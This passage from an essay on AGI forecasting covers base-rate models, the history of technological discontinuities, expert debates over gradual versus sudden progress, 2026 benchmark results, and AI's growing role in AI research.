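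The figure for mathematics comes from AI Impacts, which looked at how long notable conjectures took to resolve and did not choose them for difficulty. These data are the best of the four, but proving a theorem is not much like building AGI.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best guess. That range gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 9%. He called all four arguments fairly weak and thought someone could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

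Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. A trial can be a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have worked on AI, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system. A doubling then counts as about seventy trials, so rapid growth means many trials in a few years. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 4% to 8% when he counts researchers, and to 15% when he counts computing power. Anyone who agrees with Kokotajlo that engines largely set the date of powered flight should prefer the estimate based on computing power. Davidson averaged the three estimates and gave a 10% weight to AGI being impossible, for a final figure of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave figures from 1% to 18%.

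### Correcting for missing failures

All 11 technologies on Davidson's list succeeded. In his model, if the chance of success in the first year of work is 1/X, the median wait from the start of work is X − 1 years. A median of 75 years therefore suggests a first-year chance of 1/76, about four times his best guess.

The list leaves out abandoned projects and unfinished ones such as fusion power. Nobody knows what share of ambitious efforts ever succeed. If only a third do, then only a sixth of all efforts succeed within 75 years, because half of the successes come by then. The formula becomes 75 ÷ (X − 1 + 75) = 1/6, so X is 376.

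The same calculation works for other shares. The last column gives the chance of AGI in the ten years from 2026, after seventy years of failure:

| Share of efforts that ever succeed | X | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| All | 76 | 6.5% |
| 40% | 301 | 2.6% |
| One third | 376 | 2.2% |
| One tenth | 1,426 | 0.7% |

Davidson lowered his cautious estimate to allow for this bias. His 1/300 amounts to assuming that about 40% of such efforts succeed, which may be too high or too low. The correction is also rough because his model assumes that any effort eventually succeeds if people continue it. The model can therefore match a one-third success rate at 75 years, but not over all time.

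Still, the table shows that missing failures can matter only so much. The ten-year chance falls below 1% only if the great majority of serious, well-funded searches for a feasible technology never succeed. That could be checked against research funders' records, although abandoned projects leave fewer records than successful ones.

### When the search began

Someone who thinks that LLMs are a dead end might object to counting from 1956. On this view, the search for whatever comes after LLMs has hardly started, and decades of work on other kinds of AI are no evidence about it. If that search began five years ago, the chance of success in the next ten years changes like this:

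| First-trial probability | Counting from 1956 (n = 70) | Counting from five years ago (n = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% | 15.6% |

The choice of starting date affects an optimist's forecast much more than a pessimist's. Someone who initially gave AGI even odds within fifty years has reason to be less optimistic after seventy years of failure, and a later starting date would discard that evidence. It would hardly change the forecast of someone who expected AGI to take centuries, because that person already expected the early decades to end without success.

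In Davidson's model, the long failure of AI research to produce AGI cannot by itself push the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5%, although people often cite that failure as a reason to think AGI is remote. A lower estimate has to come mainly from having expected, before AI research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Resetting the clock without changing X is a problem. A search for one new idea may be easier than building AGI, or the idea may leave most of the work still to do, as the first copper oxide superconductor did. Five years is also a convenient choice, because researchers were looking for alternatives to neural networks, and for better neural networks, long before ChatGPT.

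### What the model leaves out

Davidson's imaginary recluse knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson chose this deliberately, as a starting point that other evidence could then change. But he acknowledged that for some people the most important evidence is what he left out, namely how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is approaching. He thought this omission made his near-term forecasts too high, since the AI systems of the time were clearly far less capable than AGI.

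That criticism has weakened over time. Davidson used information up to the end of 2020, about two years before the release of ChatGPT, and Coefficient Giving, the funder that published the report under its old name, Open Philanthropy, now warns that some of it may be out of date. In the simple version with X = 300, the years since then count only as six more failures, which lower the chance of AGI in the following year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370. Progress short of AGI could not have raised it. His projections also assumed that spending on computing would reach $1 billion by 2036. AI companies' plans for data centres passed that sum long ago, though a data centre does more than train one system. The 8% is therefore what a careful person could infer from base rates in 2021 rather than a current forecast.

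Assuming a constant chance each year does less damage than it might seem. Davidson compared his model with others in which researchers have to complete several steps in order. In those, the yearly chance starts very low, rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades the two kinds of model agreed to within a factor of two, because neither contains any information about how many steps remain. He tried only a few such models and did not claim to have settled the matter.

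The choice of reference classes is harder to defend. Reviewers suggested others, including hard business problems and what Davidson called "crazy-hard ancient ambitions", such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead cheaply into gold. If AGI belongs with those ambitions, X should be far larger than 300. But the same list included flying to the Moon, which people did in 1969. One reviewer, the philosopher Alan Hájek, had argued that every account of probability faces some version of the reference class problem. Davidson credits him and Jeremy Strasser with the point that a forecaster who places AGI in several classes of differing difficulty should hold any estimate less firmly, which in the model means using fewer imaginary successes.

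Epoch AI likewise concluded that the choice of classes makes a very large difference to the result. Its summary mistakenly gives 4% as Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability. That figure is his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036, and a first-trial probability of 4% would raise that chance to about 15%.

### How often technology jumps

The other large collection of cases concerns how often technologies depart from their trends. If they almost never do, people should be able to see AGI approaching, even if it depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. But a missing ingredient could bring AGI with little warning if such departures are common.

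AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) measures a discontinuity in technological progress by how many years it is ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose a record had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and has now reached 800. The 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the earlier rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. The researchers called a discontinuity large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly broke from it.

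They examined 38 trends (37 in Grace's account) and found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more. Of these, 39 were large, and 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14:

| Year | Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
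| 1866 | Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | Altitude | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | over 100 |
| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Power of explosives by weight | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | First intercontinental missile | Speed of carrying a military load across the Atlantic | about 500 |
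| 1987 | Yttrium-barium-copper oxide | Superconducting temperature | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust discontinuity. Because the researchers had gone looking for discontinuities, AI Impacts presents this share as at best a loose upper bound for technology in general. Even in this sample, the trends averaged only about one such discontinuity per thousand years, or roughly a 1% chance per decade.

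The size of a jump also depends heavily on what is measured and what earlier trend is assumed. As Grace describes it, the first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send a message of 98 words and failed after about a month. For anything longer than about 1,400 words, a ship was faster. The *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship and lost money for years. It counts as a 400-year jump if ships are assumed to have been growing at a steady or exponential rate, but as a jump of only 11 or 13 years if the fitted curve was already accelerating.

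Trends were smoother when they measured something closer to a technology's purpose. Sixteen of the trends followed a single feature of a product, such as the height of a building, and 11 of those contained a large discontinuity. Six followed something nearer to what the product was for, such as how much cotton one person could clean in a day, and none of those contained a large discontinuity. With only six trends this could be chance, but it suggests that a jump on an AI benchmark need not mean a jump in useful work.

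The sample includes two trends from AI: the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, and the error rates in an image-recognition contest. Neither had a discontinuity of even ten years. The image-recognition result is weak because there were only two earlier years of contest results to compare with AlexNet, the neural network that won in 2012.

The transatlantic flight of 1919 is probably the case most relevant to a missing ingredient. The Wrights' first aeroplane had a top speed of around 30 miles per hour, about the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aircraft lacked the range to cross for another 16 years, and they kept getting faster in that time. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown made the crossing, they averaged about four times the speed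 of the fastest liner, so the record for crossing speed reflected all those years of gradual improvement at once. AI could follow a similar pattern. If AGI needs one ability that present systems lack, their other abilities can keep improving in the meantime, and whoever supplies the missing one will benefit from all of them.

### Korzekwa's four patterns

*Observed patterns around major technological advancements* (Korzekwa, 2022) uses AI Impacts' cases to describe what usually happens around a big advance. Korzekwa had not rigorously checked how widely the patterns hold.

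The first version of a new technology is almost always of little practical use. Alcock and Brown, for example, barely made it across the ocean. Korzekwa's explanation is that inventors give up whatever else they can to get something to work at all, as the builders of a long-range aircraft give up its ability to carry bombs. He considered nuclear weapons the clearest exception, and thought that the urgency of the war and the scarcity of materials had forced the Manhattan Project to skip the useless prototype. A reader disagreed, arguing that the physics makes any nuclear bomb powerful. Korzekwa answered that lasers had at least as large a physical advantage over earlier lights, yet the first laser was not much use, because its builders were free to make a poor one and improve it.

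Progress then tends to speed up. Within ten years of the first nuclear weapons, the United States had bombs about a thousand times as powerful. Korzekwa was less sure of this pattern, since computer chips improved at a steady rate through several changes of technology. The superconductors are another reason for doubt, because their burst of progress lasted only a few years.

Korzekwa also found that lesser-known advances usually come before the famous one. For example, explosive flashes developed during the Manhattan Project were far brighter than earlier lamps and came 15 to 20 years before powerful lasers. This pattern may only reflect the general acceleration of technology over the last three centuries, when most of his cases occurred. If progress keeps speeding up, every advance follows a period of unusually fast progress. He thought this might explain the whole pattern but was not entirely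 convinced.

Korzekwa's last pattern is that experts often disagree about what will work right up to the moment when something does. Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin, insisted that it was suitable only for infections on the surface of the body, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain went on to develop it as an injection. Korzekwa distinguished this uncertainty from confusion. The penicillin researchers argued about details but mostly knew what they did not know. He conceded to a reader that flight might be a counterexample, because he had the impression that everyone was rather confused in 1903. The Wrights were not, and by then could list most of their remaining problems. Fission fits less well, because before December 1938 physicists did not know that they were missing anything about uranium.

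AI researchers disagree a lot about how to reach AGI, but this is poor evidence for or against AGI being near. Korzekwa only looked at searches that succeeded, and researchers also disagree in fields where success is a century away or never comes.

The same reader objected that Korzekwa's examples relied heavily on a project that had looked for abrupt change, and that AI might develop more like mobile phones. Korzekwa agreed that this was basically right. Another reader objected that the patterns were too flexible to be proved wrong. With enough freedom to choose the measure and the period, someone can make any invention look like the next step in a smooth trend. This is a fair objection to using the patterns to rule out a jump, but a weaker one to the practical advice they suggest, which is that the first AGI might be expensive and clumsy, and that people should not be too reassured if it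 is.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual progress

Much of this research developed around a disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. They debated it at length with several colleagues in 2021.

Christiano argues that making a technology much better usually takes a lot of work, and that where the rewards are large, many people will already be doing that work. A small group can therefore get far ahead only in a neglected field. In 1903 aviation was tiny and the Wrights' machine was worth little money at first, so two people could lead the field. Machine learning and computer chips are big industries, and Christiano expected progress in them to become smoother as they grew. He pictured an enormous industry developing powerful AI without any one decisive invention.

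He also thought that Yudkowsky's outlook ought to have produced many false alarms. Batteries, solar panels and robots get a little better every year, and predictably so. This should constantly surprise anyone who expects sudden leaps, unless they have some reason to treat AGI differently.

Yudkowsky said he doesn't rely much on base rates for AGI, because AGI is mostly its own case and not very much like the aircraft industry. The best comparison he could see was human evolution, in which fairly small changes to a primate brain led to science and spacecraft. He also doubted that adding people always makes progress smoother, since a core research group often stops improving beyond about fifty members.

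Yudkowsky used Steve Jobs as an example to show that plausible arguments for gradual change can fail. Apple could offer a successor almost unlimited money and recruit from anywhere in the world, but Yudkowsky said it could not find anyone 90% as good. Christiano replied that we can learn little about trends in technology from differences between people. Carl Shulman, another participant, added that this scarcity is statistically normal, because people who are exceptional in several ways at once are far rarer than people who are exceptional in one.

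Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that prominent debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes more than disagreements about AI. The exchange over Jobs supports this, but at other points the participants disagreed about AI itself. Rohin Shah, who shared much of Christiano's view, was willing to start from about a 5% chance of a drastic jump and revise it as he learned more. He agreed that entirely new physics, as with nuclear weapons, would be a reason to move away from 5%, though he would still have given some weight to the record of past technologies. But he saw nothing about general intelligence that made it a comparable break from existing neural networks. Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger thought the human brain was such a break, and that the history of ships and steam engines hardly matters once you know you are building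 something like a brain.

Holden Karnofsky, then the head of Open Philanthropy, worried about giving AGI more than a 5% chance of a sudden leap on the grounds that nobody could rule it out. He did not see how he could then avoid doing the same for every start-up with a plausible story about revolutionizing its industry, even though most of them never do.

One reader disputed the 5% itself, based on the histories of some fifty technologies chosen without looking for jumps. The reader judged that about a quarter of them had plausibly had a big one. Others disputed individual entries. For example, the transistor design that the reader had marked as a possible big jump was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. A better objection was that the count covered each technology's entire history. AI might well have a big jump at some point, but not when it becomes AGI.

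Nate Soares summed up the disagreement by asking where AI now stands in the story of flight. In Christiano's version, AlexNet was AI's equivalent of the Wrights' first aeroplane, and people are now in the long period of making aircraft bigger and more useful. In Yudkowsky's version, AI's equivalent of that first flight hasn't happened yet. This is close to the question of whether AGI needs a missing ingredient, and the history of technology can't provide an answer.

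Even if Christiano is right, AGI could still be near, because progress can be both gradual and fast. His argument is about how much warning there would be. It has probably become stronger since 2021 for the methods that AI companies fund heavily, but it is weaker for methods that hardly anyone is funding.

### Byrnes on an undiscovered paradigm

In 2025, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain might inspire AGI, put forward one of the boldest versions of the missing-ingredient view. He believes that LLMs will never become AGI, however much companies add to them. He thinks the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses a fairly simple learning method that nobody has yet discovered. He expects researchers to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at essentially everything, within about two years of having a version of this method that does anything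 impressive. He also expects it to need so little computing power that a single gaming graphics card might be enough.

Byrnes partly agrees with the objection that someone would have found such a valuable method by now. He accepts that where there is a lot of money to be made, sudden breakthroughs rarely unlock huge new abilities that people could have had many years earlier. He offers a few exceptions, namely wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The first three are poor models for AGI because none needed a large research effort. He notes that physicists had to learn more about the nucleus before the chain reaction was possible, but says that AI may similarly depend on some piece of understanding that is still missing.

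He also points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. A proof has long carried a $1 million prize, and the fact that nobody has claimed it doesn't show that no proof exists, or even that the proof is complicated. This is a good answer to anyone who says an undiscovered method is impossible. But as evidence about timing it counts against his view, because conjectures of that kind are in the reference class with a first-trial probability of about 1/170.

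Byrnes guesses that the new paradigm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years", and adds that nobody really knows. That is hopeful by Davidson's formula. If the search began five years ago, even odds of success within 25 years require X to be 21 or less, which makes the first-trial probability more than twice Davidson's optimistic estimate. If it began in 1956, no value of X gives even odds. Byrnes's estimate therefore has to rest on his views about brains and AI rather than on the record of past searches.

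Some readers objected that the brain is not simple, so it is a strange example of a simple method. Byrnes answers that the brain's whole design has to fit into a small genome, along with instructions for the rest of the body. Another reader observed that several alternatives to the Transformer had matched its performance without clearly beating it, which might mean that most gains come from scale and that there is no better method to find. Someone else pointed out that the same result could equally mean that the entire approach has a ceiling.

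Christiano's followers would expect weaker versions of the new method to appear first and give some warning. Byrnes replies that something would have to slow researchers down between the first impressive version and superintelligence, and that he can't think what it would be. But in earlier cases, researchers often did not foresee the obstacles. NIF's designers did not anticipate the problems that would delay them for ten years, and nobody in 1987 could say why superconductors would stall.

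Another reader argued the opposite from the same premise. If LLMs fail, there is no good reason to expect a replacement within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have worked on the brain for a very long time without finding its main algorithm. One reply was that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for the search to begin in earnest. By one rough estimate, a training run using as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. The person who replied thought this argument alone should not raise anyone's estimate for the next ten years above about 25%. With the clock starting today, even 25% corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1 in 31, which is higher than the figure for any of Davidson's four classes.

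## How the search for AGI differs from all of these cases

Byrnes and his critics argued about how long it would take to find a replacement for LLMs, but many AI researchers don't think AGI needs one. None of the earlier searches had a dispute of quite this kind. By the 1990s, fusion physicists broadly agreed that a large enough tokamak would release more energy than its heating supplied. AI researchers disagree about whether they are like those physicists, who needed a bigger machine, or like Szilard in 1934, who needed a fact that nobody had discovered.

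### Whether anything is missing

Test results from 2026 have made it harder to argue that current methods lack something essential. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The ARC Prize foundation, which runs the test, found that people can solve all of the games. Systems are scored on whether they finish and how few moves they need.

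When the test appeared in March 2026, the best score was 0.5%, as Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, two leading models still scored below that in May. Then the scores rose quickly:

| 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March | Best at launch | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% |
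| Early July | GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7.8% |
| Late July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |

The last figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results from two setups. In the standard setup, a model remembers only the notes it writes as it plays. In the second, OpenAI's software preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long sessions. Astra's best score in the second setup was 99.9%. Many news reports mistakenly compared this with GPT-5.6's 7.8%, which came from the standard setup. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says the outlet had made the same mistake.

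At the same effort setting, Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 98.6% in the other, so much of what it seemed to lack was a way to retain its own reasoning. Hassabis said AGI may need better memory, and OpenAI's engineers supplied enough of it for these games with software around the model. This is still far from continual learning, because playing the games doesn't change the underlying network.

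Other companies soon had similar results. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 97.5% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. The list doesn't give the setup for each score, and its figure for GPT-6 matches the higher of Astra's two results, so these later scores are not comparable with the 62.7%.

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". Astra's result nine months later might mean that this was wrong or that OpenAI had found some of the new ideas, but we can't tell which from the scores.

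LeCun still considers LLMs a dead end, as Dina (2026) reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*. One of his arguments, which CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi* sets out, compares how much data an LLM and a four-year-old have taken in. The LLM learns from 20 to 30 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) at about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain, which comes to about 115 terabytes. So the child has taken in at least as much raw data as the LLM, and most of it concerned how the physical world behaves, which people seldom write down.

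LeCun's arithmetic is right, but bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, and children born blind still grow up to be generally intelligent. Companies now train models on images and video as well as text. LeCun's comparison supports the narrower claim that text leaves out much of what children learn from.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued for decades that neural networks need explicit symbols and rules to reason reliably about unfamiliar problems. ARC Prize observed Astra turning each game into a compact "symbolic world model", which bears on both his view and LeCun's. Astra tracked objects and planned moves in a shorthand it invented. When researchers let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened.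 A supporter of Marcus could say that Astra succeeded by using symbols, as he said AI would have to. Someone who thinks nothing is missing could reply that nobody had to build the symbols in. LeCun could point out, as ARC Prize also acknowledges, that these games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike the physical world.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, has a different reason for doubt. He argues that the recent leaps came mostly in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check each answer and the model can practise millions of times. An AI learning to run a profitable café this way might first have to run 100,000 cafés at a loss. He also notes that when AI systems master one test, nobody knows whether one more layer of ability remains or ten. In July GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on its successor, ARC-AGI-3. AI systems had mastered ARC-AGI-3 by the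 autumn, but we still don't know how many layers are left.

The games in ARC-AGI-3 were supposed to test whether a model can infer a goal, but a model can apparently infer the aim of every game and still misread a request from a person. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complained that GPT-6.2 Astra solved extremely hard problems but struggled to work out what its user wanted.

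How much these results should change someone's estimates depends on how surprising the results would be if an ingredient were missing. Take again the person who put the chance of a missing ingredient at 75% and the chance of AGI within ten years at 22.5%. Suppose they think the results of 2026 were twice as likely if nothing was missing. Their odds that something is missing fall from 3:1 to 3:2, or 60%, and their chance of AGI within ten years rises to 30%. The dispute adds uncertainty, and the latest evidence favours earlier arrival.

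*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report from Google DeepMind, says that progress might continue without major obstacles until at least 2030, or that current methods might reach their "natural" limits by then. It attributes most past gains in efficiency to many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs like the Transformer. If that pattern continues, there may never be a single moment when someone finds the missing ingredient.

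### A finish line that moves with the wording

People disagree about what to measure to tell whether AGI has been achieved. They also disagreed about what counted as success in fusion, since reaching Q above 1 and producing net electricity are decades apart. But physicists agree on how to measure the energy in both cases.

AI Impacts' 2023 survey gives an unusually clear idea of how much the wording matters, because the organisers chose at random which question each researcher would answer:

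| Machines can do this better and more cheaply than people | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The second pair of dates should therefore be no later than the first. Instead, the median forecast was 69 years later, although the two groups of researchers had no reason to differ in their knowledge of AI. Perhaps "task" makes people think of something short and self-contained, while "occupation" makes them think of everything a surgeon or plumber does.

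Ord forecasts a different milestone, AI that could take over the world and would at least double the speed of scientific progress. His median is 2038, earlier than either of the survey's medians, even though his standard sounds more alarming. His forecast is also newer and is one person's view, so we can't attribute the difference to wording alone. His 80% range runs from about three years to more than a century.

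When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era", but the company did not officially declare that it had built AGI (Bauschard 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. It published no result for Astra on GDPval, its test of realistic office and professional tasks (EconoTimes, *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%*), so whether Astra meets that definition remains an open question.

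ARC Prize defines AGI differently, as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". When OpenAI's software preserved its reasoning, Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels in ARC Prize's games, and about half as many moves per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. It still declined to call Astra AGI, because the games cover only a small part of what people can learn.

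Bauschard reads Brockman's remark as a claim that people may one day look back on Astra as the start of an era. On that reading, nobody can check the claim now. Historians of superconductivity decided when the search began after they knew how it ended, but historians of AGI may be able to decide both when the search began and when it ended.

Differing definitions of AGI widen the range of dates on which someone might reasonably say it has arrived, though they don't change how soon it is developed. More knowledge about AI would not remove that part of the uncertainty. Someone comparing two forecasts should first check what each forecaster would accept as AGI.

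### Selling the unfinished version

AI sells very well even though it falls short of AGI. In November 2026, for example, customers could use GPT-6.2 Astra for $20 a month. By contrast, a fusion reactor below break-even produces no net power to sell, and the Wrights could not sell a machine that almost flew. Superconductors are the closest earlier case, since hospitals bought scanners with helium-cooled magnets without waiting for a room-temperature material. But scanner sales never paid for a search on anything like the scale of the search for AGI.

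Genewein and colleagues estimate how much investment contributes. Each year, computing power per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5, investment in computing hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by at least 3. The product is 11.25, so AI developers can do roughly eleven times as much each year as the year before. If investment stopped growing but the other two trends continued, the factor would be 4.5, and a thousandfold increase would take 4.6 years instead of 2.9.

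On these figures, a halt in investment growth would slow AI progress without stopping it. The slowdown might be larger than they imply, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. Fusion had no comparable second source of progress when governments became reluctant to pay for larger tokamaks.

LeCun thinks the money is at risk. Constantin (2026), in *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*, reported that he warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices. LeCun had an interest in saying this because he was raising $1 billion for his own alternative, but the risk is real. Sales can pay for research only if customers pay more than the service costs to provide. A crash would probably also hurt people working on alternatives to LLMs, since they depend on many of the same investors.

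Commercial success can also narrow the search. A company with millions of customers has good reasons to improve the product they already use, and its engineers, software and data centres suit that product. If the missing ingredient requires a very different design, most of the money will not go towards it. OpenAI and its partners said they might spend $500 billion on data centres, 500 times LeCun's $1 billion.

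The number of people exploring unusual ideas can still grow when their share of the field shrinks. Suppose 100 people work on AI and 20 of them are exploring unusual ideas. If the field grows to 1,000 people and the share falls to 5%, that number rises to 50. The search would slow down only if the share fell faster than the field grew, or if the popular approach attracted the people who would have had the best unusual ideas.

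So if larger versions of current systems are enough to reach AGI, these sales are a strong reason to expect it sooner. If something is missing, the sales probably still help, because the computers, data and customers for a new method would already exist. The Wrights, by contrast, had to have their own engine built, and Szilard had to beg for $6,000.

### AI that works on AI research

AI systems now do a substantial part of the work of improving AI, whereas aircraft did not design better aircraft and reactors do not help physicists think. AlphaFold, itself a product of AI, shows that neural networks can also advance another science.

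In September 2026 Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company used a scale from Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

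To get the figure, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records and messages written in July and sorted them into 378 detailed categories, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level. Anthropic therefore used Claude to grade Claude, on records that outsiders can't inspect. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, presents the figure as one of several the company released to show how fast AI is developing.

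The share of tasks also doesn't measure the gain in speed. If the 26% of tasks had once taken 26% of everyone's time and now took none, and the rest took as long as before, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining tasks, or smaller, if researchers spend their time waiting for experiments to finish or checking Claude's work.

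Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this kind of help would become a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps speeding up without more researchers or computing power. Their basic condition is

s + r × c > 1

Here s is the percentage by which yearly progress in algorithms rises when algorithms get 1% better, without any help from AI. It is usually well below 1, because researchers find the easy improvements first. The other two numbers describe AI's help. The first, c, is how much AI's capabilities rise when algorithms get 1% better, and the second, r, is how much yearly progress rises when AI gets 1% more capable.

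If the total is 0.7, a 10% improvement in algorithms raises yearly progress by only about 7%. Yearly progress is then smaller relative to what researchers already have, so growth slows. If the total is 1.2, the same improvement raises yearly progress by about 12%, and growth speeds up.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from limited data that a one-point rise in a standard index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports suggest the actual gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs) appeared. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough", though they seem to be getting stronger. In a 2026 note for METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

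This condition is analogous to the multiplication factor k in fission. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the analogy explicit using a number that compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. AI could pass 1 before anyone noticed an acceleration, and it could also improve rapidly without ever passing 1. Rapid progress is therefore poor evidence that a runaway process has begun.

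Fermi's team could measure k directly, but nobody outside the AI companies can directly measure the equivalent for AI, which is how much it is speeding up its own development. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public tests can't reveal this. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes the available information as patchy and almost all disclosed voluntarily.

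Ord doubts that the feedback will lead to an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he stresses the time it takes to get from one generation of AI to the next. If every generation takes six months, there are only twenty in a decade, and twenty finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one. If instead the first takes six months, the next three, then six weeks, and so on, infinitely many would fit into a single year. Growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generations keep getting shorter like this, but building data centres and training large models take time. Ord also shows that AI could improve faster than exponentially without reaching infinity in a finite time, so an acceleration could still be dramatic.

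His other argument is that coding may not be what holds AI research back. Researchers also have to decide which experiments are worth running, notice which conceptual problems matter and invent new kinds of system, and he says AI has not yet shown that it can do these things. He distinguishes steady improvement on a known measure, which current models may manage, from rare ideas such as the neural network. Anthropic agrees that large gaps remain in its models' ability to choose goals. If AGI needs a new idea, AI may be least helpful with the most important step, which is finding that idea.

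There is some evidence against Ord's view. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical results that AI systems produced in 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and Ord was impressed when an AI disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős by connecting two separate areas of mathematics. He replies that people had already posed the question, and that choosing good questions is a further skill. He may be right, but AI doesn't have to think of the missing ingredient to help people find it sooner. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind found even the simple ideas behind the first AlphaFold because its team could try alternatives quickly. AI that writes and runs experiments lets every researcher try more alternatives.

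According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI said in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to meet its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's rules, a model met that threshold if it helped about as much as giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer. Such help makes an earlier arrival of AGI more likely, but nobody yet knows by how much.

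### The brain as an existence proof

The human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, but scientists understand it much less well than people understood birds and the Sun before they succeeded in using the same principles. Cayley had separated lift from propulsion about a century before the Wrights flew, and Bethe explained the Sun's reactions before anyone tried to build a fusion power plant. Neuroscientists know a great deal about individual brain cells, but nobody can state a condition for intelligence comparable to Lawson's condition for a self-heating plasma.

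A complete map of the brain's wiring would not necessarily help. In 1986 biologists published the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells (the human brain has about 86 billion), but for decades nobody could reproduce the worm's behaviour from the map alone.

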